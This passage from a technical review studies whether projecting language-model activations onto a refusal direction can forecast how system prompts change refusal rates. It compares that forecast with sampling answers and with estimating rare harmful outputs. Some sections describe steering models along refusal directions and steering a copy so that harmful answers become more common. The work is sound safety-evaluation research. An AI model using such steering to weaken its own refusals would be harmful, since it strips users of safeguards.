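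A few coordinates with very large values can dominate a dot product. Goel and colleagues ignored the five coordinates with the largest average magnitude at each layer, both when they estimated the direction and when they projected onto it.

### Why equal shifts have unequal effects

Suppose the fitted curve for some model is

$$\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.4 + 1.2m$$

where $p$ is the probability of refusal. The numbers are invented. Now suppose a new system prompt moves four requests by the same amount, half a unit:

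| $m$ without the prompt | $m$ with the prompt | Predicted refusal without | Predicted refusal with | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | −2.0 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| −0.5 | 0.0 | 45.0% | 59.9% | 14.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 73.1% | 83.2% | 10.1 |
| 2.5 | 3.0 | 96.8% | 98.2% | 1.4 |
| Average | | 55.5% | 63.3% | 7.8 |

The shift has the most effect on requests that the model refuses about half the time, and hardly any on requests that it nearly always refuses. The same prompt would therefore appear to have a large effect on a borderline test set and almost none on a plainly harmful one. The forecast of 7.8 points applies only to these four requests.

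A forecast has to apply the curve to each request's projection first and then average the results. For example, if two requests have projections of $m = -2$ and $m = 3$, the curve gives 12% and 98%, which average to 55%. Applying the curve to their average projection of 0.5 gives 73% instead. A forecast made from a prompt's average projection can therefore be wrong by a wide margin even if the curve is perfect.

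The curve accounts for saturation in behavior, where $m$ keeps rising but the refusal rate is already at its maximum. It can't correct for saturation in the projection itself, where a stronger safety prompt doesn't move the projection any further. Saturated requests are also of little use for estimating the slope. If the data included only plainly harmful requests that the model always refuses, almost any steep curve would fit.

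A less visible problem is where the slope comes from. Harmful requests usually lie much further along the direction than harmless ones, whatever the system prompt. In a fit that pools everything, the slope of 1.2 would mostly describe what happens when one request replaces another, yet the forecast uses it for what happens when one system prompt replaces another. To check whether the two slopes agree, researchers can split the projection into the request's value without a system prompt, $m_0$, and the shift that the prompt adds:

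$$\text{logit}(p) = a + b\,m_0 + g\,(m - m_0)$$

If $b$ and $g$ are about equal, the single curve is good enough. But if $b$ is 1.2 and $g$ is 0.3, moving a request from 0.5 to 1.0 raises its predicted refusal rate from 73% to 76% instead of 83%. The pooled curve would then overstate the effect of every system prompt, even if it fit the pooled data very well.

A system prompt could also change $a$, which is equivalent to changing the refusal threshold. Goel and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that written guidance can do this. Researchers can estimate $a$ for a prompt they have tested, but they can't determine it for a new one from the projection. The best they can do is measure how much $a$ varies among tested prompts and widen the forecast's error range to match. The slope will also differ between models, so each model needs its own curve.

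### Four things that can bias the measurement

A projection from the wrong layer might miss most of what a system prompt does. Usama and Chang found that system prompts mostly change contiguous bands of layers, and that the share of layers affected ranges from 3.6% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B to 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B. However, their similarity index is a poor guide to which layer to use, because it subtracts the average activation over tokens before comparing. If a system prompt added the same vector to every token's activation, the index would stay at exactly 1, however far the projection moved.

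*EmoRSS* trains a classifier at each layer to tell refused requests from answered ones, and uses the classifiers to find where the two separate most clearly. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) fixes its layers in advance, at 36%, 62.5% and 75% of the model's depth. Either method is defensible, but it is a mistake to choose the layer that gives the best forecast and then report its accuracy on the same prompts. Karny and colleagues did something like this with their trait scores. They picked layer 20 because scores there best fit the trait levels requested in 25 synthetic prompts per trait, and they report the fit from those same regressions, so it is probably somewhat worse on new prompts.

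**Token position.** Researchers should estimate the direction and measure the projection at the same point in the text. In *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), directions estimated at the last token of the prompt separated the two groups of training activations extremely well, with a maximum $d'$ between 5.2 and 29.3 ($d'$ measures the separation of activations, not of refusals). But when the researchers projected activations from open-ended answers onto those directions, the sign of the projection was unrelated to whether the answer showed the behavior, which they attribute to the change of position.

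Karny and colleagues' method has the opposite mismatch, because it builds trait vectors from averages over whole answers but projects the final token of the system prompt onto them. They found that scores were stable only if the system prompt consisted of complete, properly punctuated sentences, which suggests that the result depends partly on which token comes last. Measuring at the last token of the template avoids this, since that token is always the same, and by then the model has processed both the system prompt and the request. A projection taken at the end of the system prompt comes before the user's message, so it can't show that a prompt moves harmful requests further than harmless ones.

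**Prompt length.** Karny and colleagues suspect that their shorter prompts got larger scores because averaging over more tokens adds noise, but their score comes from one token, so this explanation seems unlikely. Usama and Chang found no clear link between a prompt's length and how many layers it changed. This is weak evidence against a length effect, because their safety prompts averaged 15.0 tokens and their persona prompts 13.8, while real system prompts can run to thousands. A simple control is to add neutral text of various lengths, such as a description of the company's opening hours, and see whether the projection changes when the refusal rate doesn't. If the projection does change, the fit should include prompts of many lengths within each family.

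The refusal direction may depend on the system prompt used during extraction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* estimated its direction from 450 harmful and 450 harmless requests, all under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." Others might use no system prompt or a safety prompt. A safety prompt could shift the model's activations on harmless requests partway toward refusal, so the difference in means might be shorter or point elsewhere. "No system prompt" can also be ambiguous, since some chat templates insert a default one if the user leaves it out.

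*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering vectors extracted with different types of prompt had similar effects on behavior. But vectors with similar effects can still give different projections. A vector may have a component that doesn't affect the behavior when the vector is added to the activations, but a system prompt that moves activations along that component will still change the projection. The safest check is to estimate the direction twice, with and without a system prompt, and see whether the two forecasts agree.

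### Testing on families the fit has never seen

Gupta and Tanwisuth's 72 system prompts, nine in each of eight families, would suit this test well. Researchers could leave out all nine Refuse prompts, fit on the other 63, and then forecast the nine. This is much harder than forecasting 14 prompts chosen at random, because nearly all of those would have similar prompts from the same family among the other 58, and researchers could forecast them well just by identifying the family. Leaving out a whole family also matches a deployer's situation more closely, at least when the new prompt asks for something nobody has tried.

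*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) predicts how steering one behavior will affect others, using only data from ordinary runs without steering. For each behavior they forecast, the researchers selected a setting of their model by cross-validation on the remaining behaviors, so the measured side effects of the held-out behavior couldn't influence its own forecast. For a refusal forecast, the choice of layer, the scale of $m$ and the decision to use one slope or two should likewise all come from the fitting families.

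A small forecast error means little unless a simple guess would have a larger one. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's data, a guess that ignored activations and used the other families' refusal rate for the Refuse family would be off by only 5.3 percentage points. A projection-based forecast has to beat that, and it should also put the nine prompts within a family in roughly the right order.

A forecast from the projection should also beat one from the prompt's wording. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) used logistic regression to measure which features of a prompt lead to false refusals, without access to activations. Models tended to refuse more when the prompt didn't force them to choose an answer. Llama-3 8B refused 54.64% of the time under the least restrictive wordings when judging offensive text, but wording made little or no difference when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows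 from another. If a few features of the text predict refusal rates as well as the projection does, there is little reason to measure activations.

Researchers should also check calibration. If the curve predicts about 80% refusal for a set of request-prompt pairs, the model should refuse in about 80% of them. A forecast can rank prompts correctly and still fail this check, for instance if it predicts changes twice as large as the real ones.

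### Persona vectors, and why extreme prompts flatter a correlation

The closest positive evidence concerns character traits and comes from a method that *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes. For a trait such as sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), a strong language model writes pairs of system prompts, one to bring the trait out and one to suppress it. The model under study answers questions under both. The persona vector is the difference in mean activation between answers that show the trait and answers that don't. Before the model starts answering a new prompt, one projects the activation at the prompt's last token onto this vector. According to Lambert, the projection predicts how strongly the answer will express the trait.

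A refusal forecast would use nearly the same procedure. But sycophancy, hallucination and the other traits are different from refusal, and Lambert gives no figure for how closely projection and expression agree. Even an overall correlation would be hard to interpret without a second one calculated only among prompts of the same kind.

Prompts written to encourage or suppress a trait lie at the extremes. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used the same method to generate prompts for 240 traits, then kept only the traits with at least ten prompt pairs whose answers scored 50 or more points apart on a 100-point scale. This is a sensible way to get a clean vector, but the correlation measured over such prompts would mostly show that the projection separates "be as flattering as possible" from "never flatter".

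Suppose half the prompts encourage a trait and half discourage it. Let $d$ be the gap between the two groups, in units of the standard deviation within a group, and assume for simplicity that it is the same for projection and for behavior. If the correlation within each group is $\rho$, the correlation over all prompts is

$$r = \frac{\rho + d^2/4}{1 + d^2/4}$$

If $\rho = 0$ and $d = 4$, then $r = 4/5 = 0.80$. The overall correlation looks excellent even though the projection gives no information about which of two encouraging prompts will have more effect. A deployer choosing between two drafts of a customer-service prompt therefore needs to know $\rho$.

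A wide range of projections inflates the correlation between projection and behavior, even when the relationship is real. Suppose behavior rises by one unit for each unit of projection, with random error that has a standard deviation of one unit. The correlation is 0.89 across prompts whose projections have a standard deviation of 2, but 0.45 across prompts whose projections have a standard deviation of 0.5. The typical forecast error is the same in both cases, so that error, in percentage points, is more useful than the correlation.

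In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had Qwen 2.5-7B play six economic games, such as deciding how much of $100 to give away, under five prompts that encouraged altruism, five that encouraged self-interest and one condition with neither. The altruistic prompts raised both a judge's altruism rating and the projection onto an altruism vector, but the selfish prompts produced ratings and projections much like those with no prompt. The agreement between rating and projection therefore seems to come largely from the difference between the altruistic prompts and everything else. Sun and Zhang also averaged activations over the answer, so the projection describes an answer the model has already given.

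Averaging can similarly make a result look stronger than it is. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) warns that averaging over 75 simulated personas cancels the noise in each one and can inflate the agreement between two measures, so it repeats the analysis with every persona kept separate. A refusal forecast has to average over requests, because a refusal rate is an average. But it shouldn't also average over the prompts in a family, because eight family averages might fall close to a line even if the 72 prompts behind them are widely scattered.

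Karny and colleagues asked 80 people to design a chatbot for emotional support and guess which traits it would show. They concluded that people misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the study could analyze, but they compared the guesses with the projection scores, not with what the chatbots said. If the scores didn't match the chatbots' behavior, some of the guesses may have been right.

### When prompts change behavior and the projection barely moves

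Empathy is the clearest counterexample so far. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied replies to people seeking emotional support. A classifier scored each reply from 0 to 2 on three aspects of empathy, including emotional reaction, which is how far the reply acknowledges what the person feels. They estimated a direction for emotional reaction by taking the mean layer 15 activation over 100 replies that showed it and subtracting the mean over 100 that didn't.

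They then gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B ten short persona prompts, such as "You are a cynical person" and "You are an engineer", and compared each with "You are a person" on the same 200 posts. The cynical persona lowered the emotional-reaction score by as much as 0.74, but no persona moved the projection by more than 0.055 in any model. In Llama and Mistral, however, steering along the same direction moved the score and the projection together. Steering moved the projection only weakly in Qwen, so the comparison is less informative for that model.

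The prompts also had larger effects than the steering. In Llama, the cynical persona lowered the score by 0.55, while subtracting the whole vector lowered it by 0.215.

The experiment is only an approximate test of a forecast. Ha and colleagues use "projection" to mean a cosine, which ignores the length of the activation. Most cosines are small in a space with thousands of dimensions, so 0.055 is small only compared with the effect of steering. The researchers also averaged over the tokens of the finished reply. This arguably makes the result more discouraging for forecasting, since we would expect a trait to be easier to detect in the reply that expresses it than in the prompt. But the token-position results in *Sweep Less, Steer More* show that this expectation can fail, so a projection taken before the reply might have behaved differently.

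Ha and colleagues also report that their three empathy directions together account for only about 3% of the squared size of the shift that personas cause. That small share doesn't by itself rule out forecasting from the projection. Three random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would account for less than 0.1%, and if the behavior depended only on movement along the empathy directions, the other 97% could be changes of vocabulary and tone that don't affect the score. The main problem for a forecast is that the score changed a great deal while the projection barely moved.

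A direction can control a behavior without registering everything else that controls it. An accelerator pedal controls a car's speed, but a car rolling downhill speeds up with the pedal untouched, and someone watching only the pedal would predict no change. In the notation of the earlier curve, suppose that refusal depends on the projection $m$ and on something else, $u$:

$$\text{logit}(p) = 0.4 + 1.2m + 2u$$

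Steering along the refusal direction changes $m$, and the refusal rate changes as expected. But when a system prompt raises $u$ from 0 to 1 and leaves $m$ at 0.5, the refusal rate rises from 73% to 95% while the forecast from $m$ stays at 73%. Steering along the refusal direction can't reveal this error because it never changes $u$.

Refusal directions may be especially prone to this because of how researchers usually estimate them. The standard method compares harmful requests with harmless ones under the same system prompt, so it finds what varies between requests. A forecast instead depends on how activations change when the system prompt changes and the requests don't. One could estimate a direction from that change by averaging activations on the same requests under system prompts that raised refusals and subtracting the average under prompts that lowered them. This direction might predict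 the effects of new prompts better, or it might just reflect the vocabulary of the prompts used to estimate it. Telling which is true would require testing its forecasts on an unfamiliar family of prompts.

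## How projection compares with sampling the model's answers

Behavioral sampling would have detected the cynical persona's effect in Ha and colleagues' experiment, because it records what the model writes. It works whether a system prompt acts through the refusal direction, a changed threshold or something nobody has measured. Its estimates have random error, since another batch of answers would give a slightly different refusal rate. A projection has almost no random error, because the same text gives practically the same activation every time. Its errors come from the curve that converts projections into refusal rates. That curve can be wrong for a particular prompt, and running more requests does not correct it.

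### What more answers can fix

If a model refuses with probability $p$ and one collects $n$ independent answers, the measured refusal rate has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If the true refusal rate is 30%, the standard error of the estimated rate is 14.5 percentage points with 10 sampled answers, 4.6 with 100 and 1.4 with 1,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many answers.

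Telling two prompts apart is harder. Gupta and Tanwisuth found a gap between Refuse prompts and the others (20.8% against 15.5%). An 80% chance of detecting a gap that size, at the usual 5% significance level, requires more than 800 independent answers under each prompt. Using the same requests with both prompts lowers the number, because differences between requests then largely cancel.

Repeated answers to one request aren't independent evidence about other requests. If a model always refused half of the requests and never refused the rest, repeating a request would add nothing. Real models are less predictable. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per prompt from reasoning models on six tests of behavior, including refusal. Depending on the model and test, between 23% and 88% of prompts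 produced both possible outcomes.

Sampling more answers doesn't remove the judge's errors. Suppose the judge recognizes 90% of refusals and mistakes 5% of other answers for refusals. A true refusal rate of 10% then appears as 13.5%, and a true rate of 50% appears as 47.5%, so a real difference of 40 points shrinks to 34. Projection has the same problem, because researchers fit its curve to answers that a judge has labeled.

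Sampling more answers also doesn't help if the requests are unlike those that users send. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. Rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst of the 25 wordings. A projection measured only on the original wordings would also miss such cases, although testing more wordings takes less work with projection because nobody has to generate and judge answers.

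### Rare failures

A small test will often miss a failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers. The chance of missing it in $n$ independent answers is $0.999^n$, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 answers. Measuring the failure's rate takes far more answers, about 25,000 for a standard error of 20% of the true rate.

If none of $n$ sampled answers is a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a safety evaluation that found no instance of one kind of misbehavior in 2,800 runs. The true rate in that case could still be as high as about 1 in 930.

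Angell and colleagues show that testing one answer per request can miss many harmful answers. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they instead sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Results like this are very sensitive to errors by the judge that labels answers as harmful. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would produce at least one false alarm. But in the same test of OLMo-3-7B, only 17.9% of requests produced an answer judged harmful, so the judge probably makes fewer false alarms than that, at least on OLMo's answers.

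Projection is a poor substitute for sampling when failures are rare. An error of one percentage point would be excellent for a forecast of refusal rates, but it is ten times as large as a failure rate of one in 1,000.

The refusal direction can, however, make sampling more efficient. Angell and colleagues sampled from a test copy of the model, steered so that harmful answers became more common, and gave each harmful answer the weight

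$$w = \frac{P_{\text{original}}(\text{answer})}{P_{\text{steered}}(\text{answer})}.$$

An answer that the steered copy is 100 times as likely to give as the original model therefore counts as one hundredth of an answer. This weighting makes the estimate unbiased in principle, so a poor direction mainly makes it less precise. Estimates from 1,000 answers generally agreed with direct estimates from 10,000, and across the tests the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling.

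Reichherzer and colleagues compared a fine-tuned model with the model it came from, amplified the difference to make failures common, and extrapolated back to the rate without amplification. With about 1,000 judged answers, they could estimate failure rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 in versions of Qwen3-8B, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. They found that estimates based on weighting could be far off when failures took several forms, because the amplified model did not always reproduce all of them.

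Methods that rely on activations alone avoid estimates of zero but can introduce a bias. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimated how often very small models (one to four layers) would output a particular token. Searching for inputs that trigger the token often found none and gave an estimate of zero. An older method that recombines parts of activations always gave a positive estimate, but its estimates tended to be too high for rare tokens because it treats those parts as independent.

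Another approach extrapolates from a small set of requests to a large deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each test request was to produce a harmful output, then projected the highest probability among many more requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. This accuracy is useful for rare risks, where the alternatives may differ a thousandfold, but it is far too coarse for comparing ordinary refusal rates.

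### How many answers a forecast is worth

For ordinary refusal rates, one can express a forecast's accuracy as a number of sampled answers. Suppose that true refusal rates across system prompts have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and that a forecast has correlation $r$ with them on prompts left out of the fit. If the forecast is linear and well calibrated, its errors have variance $s^2(1-r^2)$. Sampling $n$ answers gives an error variance of $p(1-p)/n$, which averages $E[p(1-p)]/n$ across prompts. Setting the two equal gives

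$$n = \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{s^2(1-r^2)}, \qquad E[p(1-p)] = m(1-m) - s^2.$$

With a mean of 0.3 and a spread of 0.2, the numerator is $0.21 - 0.04 = 0.17$. If the correlation is 0.8, the forecast is as accurate as $0.17 / (0.04 \times 0.36) \approx 12$ independent answers per prompt. Knowing the average accounts for about 4 of those 12, because guessing 30% for every prompt is a forecast with $r = 0$, which gives $0.17/0.04 \approx 4$.

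| Correlation $r$ | Typical error of the forecast | Answers it is worth | Answers beyond knowing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 points | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 17.3 points | 6 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 12.0 points | 12 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 6.2 points | 44 | 39 |
| 0.99 | 2.8 points | 214 | 209 |

These figures are illustrative because the real value of $r$ is unknown. Only the last column matters for ranking the prompts, because the average is the same for all of them.

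$n$ depends heavily on how different the prompts are. If $s$ is only 0.05, as it might be for several drafts of one customer-service prompt, a forecast with a correlation of 0.8 is as accurate as sampling about 231 answers, while guessing the average is as accurate as sampling 83. But the correlation would probably fall over such a narrow range. A forecast that still missed by 12 points would be much worse than guessing the average for every draft.

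### Combining a forecast with a sample

A deployer with both a forecast and some answers can average them, weighting each by its precision, which is one divided by its error variance. In the example with $r = 0.8$, the forecast has the weight of 12 answers. If it predicts a refusal rate of 40% and the model refuses 12 of 48 sampled requests, the combined estimate is

$$\frac{12 \times 40\% + 48 \times 25\%}{12 + 48} = 28\%.$$

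The forecast lowers the typical error from 6.0 points to 5.3. With 12 sampled answers, it would lower the error from 11.9 points to 8.4, so it helps most when answers are scarce. The sample's weight should be calculated from a typical refusal rate rather than the observed one, because a sample with no refusals in ten answers would otherwise seem to have no error and would receive all the weight.

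This average is only as trustworthy as the forecast's assumed error. If a prompt works by changing the refusal threshold and the forecast is 30 points too low, the combined estimate from 48 answers will be about 6 points too low. A different estimator avoids that bias. It averages the forecast over a large set of $N$ requests and corrects it with the model's actual answers to $n$ of them:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(y_j - f(x_j)\bigr)$$

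Here $f(x_i)$ is the forecast probability of refusal for request $i$, and $y_j$ is 1 if the model refused request $j$ and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the forecast averages 34% over 5,000 requests. On a random 100 of them, it averages 33% but the model refuses 26%. The forecast is 7 points too high on that sample, so the corrected estimate is $34 - 7 = 27\%$. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) notes that statisticians in several fields developed this method independently and that its estimate is unbiased for any forecast. Researchers must choose the 100 requests at random and can't also use them to fit the forecast.

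The reduction in sampled answers depends on how well the forecast distinguishes refused from answered requests under this one system prompt. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that a forecast explaining a share $R^2$ of the variation reduces the number of answers needed by about that share. With a correlation of 0.7, $R^2$ is 0.49, so about 51 answers would be needed instead of 100. Reducing sampling is a more immediate use for projections than comparing prompts, since Goel and colleagues have already shown that a projection can help identify which requests a model refuses.

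A bad forecast can still make the estimate noisier. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version with an adjustable weight on the forecast, so that a weak forecast counts for less. Choosing the weight also takes data, and *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that, for normally distributed outcomes, this version improves on plain sampling only if the correlation between forecast and outcome exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of labeled answers. With ten labeled answers, the threshold is about 0.35. It is only a rough guide for refusals, which are yes-or-no outcomes.

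### Costs, and a baseline with the same price

A projection takes one pass over the system prompt and the request. Sampling takes the same pass, then generates perhaps several hundred tokens one at a time, and a judge has to read the result. Gupta and Tanwisuth collected 2.4 million valid answers and had their judge label each one three times, for over 7 million judgments. They also tested the three proprietary models on very few requests because of the expense.

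The dot product adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a linear classifier reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. But this comparison leaves out the judged answers needed to fit the forecast. If researchers fit the curve to 60 system prompts with 200 judged answers each, they need 12,000 answers. If $r$ is 0.8 and they want to rank new prompts, the forecast saves about 8 answers per prompt, so it takes roughly 1,600 new prompts to save as many answers as the fitting used. At $r = 0.95$ it takes about 300. This calculation somewhat understates the forecast's benefit, since the 12,000 answers are also useful measurements of the first 60 prompts.

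To be worth using, projection also has to predict refusals better than the first-token refusal score, which takes the same single pass and requires no refusal direction. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used a similar score, the log-probability that Llama-3.2-3B begins its answer with "I can't". On a balanced sample, a randomly chosen refused request had a higher value than a randomly chosen answered one 76% of the time. This leaves room for improvement, but scoring a longer list of openings might provide some of it without using activations.

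A projection could also measure much the same thing as the first-token score. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a classifier on late-layer activations of Qwen3-1.7B and calculated which next tokens the classifier's direction favored. The top ten were all versions of "as", which is how the model usually begins a refusal. A projection from such a late layer may therefore add little to the first-token score. A projection from a middle layer is more likely to add information, especially when a system prompt dictates how every answer must begin.

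### Who can read the activations

A company that hosts its own model can record activations, but outsiders using a closed model normally receive only text and perhaps some token probabilities. Studies of refusal directions, from Arditi and colleagues onward, have therefore used open models. Gupta and Tanwisuth relied only on answers, so they could compare GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with open models. Of the efficient methods for rare failures, the one by Angell and colleagues needs the model's weights, and the one by Reichherzer and colleagues needs the full next-token probabilities of two related models.

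Reading a different model's activations might partly get around this. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) used activations from Qwen2.5-7B to predict the average activation over answers by Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B. The predictions were only slightly worse than those made from each target model's own activations. Training still required the target models' activations, so the method wouldn't work directly for a closed model. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) needs only the results of the target model's answers. It runs each problem through the small open model Qwen3-4B and fits a separate classifier to predict whether each candidate model will succeed.

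One could try the same for refusals, using a closed model's sampled answers as labels. The small model would then mainly extract information from the prompt's text. It couldn't show how the closed model responds internally. The developer might also change the closed model without changing its name.

### The missing head-to-head test

The closest existing comparisons don't cover refusal rates across system prompts. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, asked Llama-2-7B to continue series of numbers, and estimated its average prediction for each series from 100 samples. A small network using activations from a single pass predicted these averages with a mean squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.035 when the average of the series was used as the prediction. This is good evidence that activations can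 replace some sampling, but the next number in a series is much more narrowly defined than whether an answer will be a refusal.

Kortukov and colleagues did predict the probability of refusal, but they read activations during the model's reasoning, not before it. Their predictions for refusal and two other open-ended behaviors were typically off by 0.1 to 0.2. For a request that the model refuses half the time, sampling about 4 to 16 answers gives a similar average error. The predictions may be more accurate than this suggests, because they were compared with probabilities estimated from only ten answers each. Even a perfect prediction would appear to be off by about 0.12 on such a request.

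In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used activations from before the answer to predict how often models would solve math problems. These predictions had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.64 with the actual success rates, compared with 0.25 to 0.47 for a predictor based on word frequencies. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation for the activation-based predictions fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as the model reasoned for longer. If correlations of 0.40 to 0.64 held for refusal rates across system prompts, a forecast in the example above would be only as informative as 5 to 7 sampled answers, including the 4 from knowing the average.

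Much of the data for a proper test may already exist. Researchers could rerun Gupta and Tanwisuth's prompts and requests on the ten open models to record projections, then forecast the refusal rates for each prompt family from the other seven families. Each prompt's measured refusal rate comes from 850 answers, so its standard error is at most 1.7 percentage points, small enough for the rate to serve as the reference for the forecasts.

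Researchers should compare the forecast with the average rate, the first-token score, a predictor that uses only the prompt's text, and samples of 5, 10, 20 and 50 answers. They should leave the sampled answers out of the reference rate, or sampling will look more accurate than it is. They should also combine each small sample with the average rate, since the forecast uses that average too. They can then measure the forecast's value as the number of sampled answers needed to match its error.

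Researchers should report this number separately for harmful and harmless requests, and both within and across prompt families. With only eight families, one unusual family could decide the result, so the uncertainty estimate should reflect the number of families rather than the hundreds of thousands of answers. They would also need people to check some of the judge's labels in every family, because its errors on safe help could make an accurate forecast look wrong.

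### Ranking many prompts and certifying one

Even an imprecise forecast could help someone choose which prompts to test. Suppose a platform has 1,000 system prompts and wants to find the 100 with the highest false refusal rates. It could sample answers only for the prompts with the highest forecasts. If forecasts and true rates follow a joint normal distribution with $r = 0.8$, the 100 prompts with the highest forecasts include about 56 of the 100 it wants to find, and the top 200 include about 79. Random selections of the same sizes would include about 10 and 20.

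Testing should also include some prompts with low forecasts. Otherwise, a prompt that changes refusals without moving the projection could get a low forecast and never be tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the guidance still changed refusals when Goel and colleagues cancelled its shift in the projection.

Certifying a prompt requires the model's answers to requests like those its users will send, and a judge with measured error rates. About 3,000 independent answers without a failure would support the claim that failures occur less than once in 1,000 answers, for that prompt and that mix of requests. Editing the prompt invalidates the claim, so the tests need to be repeated even if the projection hasn't changed. A large shift in the projection is a good reason to repeat them promptly.

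## When refusal depends on more than one direction

Ablation and steering can show that a direction affects refusals, but not that every refusal depends on it or that every system prompt that adds refusals moves activations along it. A chatbot may decline because a request is dangerous, because a question lacks a necessary detail, because the task requires a body, or because its deployer has ruled out the subject. If these refusals depend on different directions, a forecast based on harmful requests could miss the effect of a system prompt that adds refusals of another kind.

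### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* estimated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two involve things the model can't do or be, and two involve incomplete or unanswerable questions. The last comes from XSTest, a benchmark of unsafe requests and harmless ones that sound similar. Each direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on 32 requests it should decline and on 32 it should answer.

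The researchers call cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 typical for these directions in Gemma-2-9B, but only 18 of the 55 pairs fall in that range, and the full range is much wider:

| Pair of directions | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crimes | 0.92 |
| General safety and hate speech | 0.70 |
| General safety and unsupported tasks | 0.30 |
| General safety and incomplete requests | 0.13 |
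| XSTest and incomplete requests | −0.06 |

The general safety direction is the one closest to Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction. It is therefore nearly perpendicular to the direction for incomplete requests.

Sampling error can't explain the gaps, because directions estimated from different samples of the same kind had average similarities of about 0.96 or higher. Ten of the 11 directions also used the same pool of harmless requests, which should make them look more alike. It is less certain that the directions reflect the reason for refusing. The researchers rewrote requests to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal, rebuilt the directions from them, and used these to steer the model. Steering with one rebuilt direction raised the number of answers in the intended style from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three others raised it by only 4 to 7, and two did not raise it.

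A result in their appendix matters more for forecasting false refusals. The usual direction compares refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones. A direction comparing refused and answered harmless requests had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the usual direction, or 0.39 when the usual direction came from XSTest. Although estimates of this false-refusal direction were less stable, with a similarity of 0.77 between halves of the data compared with 0.92 for the usual direction, a projection onto the usual direction may be of little use for predicting which harmless requests a model will decline.

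### Similar effects from different directions

Despite these differences, the parallel rise in correct and false refusals described earlier occurred with all 11 directions. At the strongest setting in Gemma, refusals of requests it should decline reached 92–100%, and false refusals reached 93–100%. The researchers describe this as a single control knob. But directions can hardly differ when nearly every answer is already a refusal, and at moderate strengths they did:

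| Direction | Strength 30: correct refusals | Strength 30: false refusals | Strength 60: correct refusals | Strength 60: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that treat the model as human | 95% | 38% | 100% | 66% |
| Unsupported tasks | 91% | 38% | 95% | 69% |
| Help with crimes | 98% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Unqualified advice | 98% | 82% | 100% | 100% |

The crime direction at strength 30 gives almost the same pair of refusal rates as the human-treatment direction at strength 60. The trade-off is similar but occurs at different strengths, so a forecast that assumed every direction changes refusal equally per unit of strength would be wrong for at least some of them. Comparisons with the unsteered models are less reliable. The test set was designed so that these models would refuse half of each group of requests, but an unsteered run of Llama refused only 44% of the requests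 it should decline and 26% of the harmless ones.

The directions differed more clearly in the reasons the models gave for refusing. In Gemma, every refusal under the unsupported-task direction cited a limitation of the model, and every refusal under the general safety direction cited harm or ethics. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the unsupported-task direction answered that it was text-based and had no body. Llama's reasons were more mixed.

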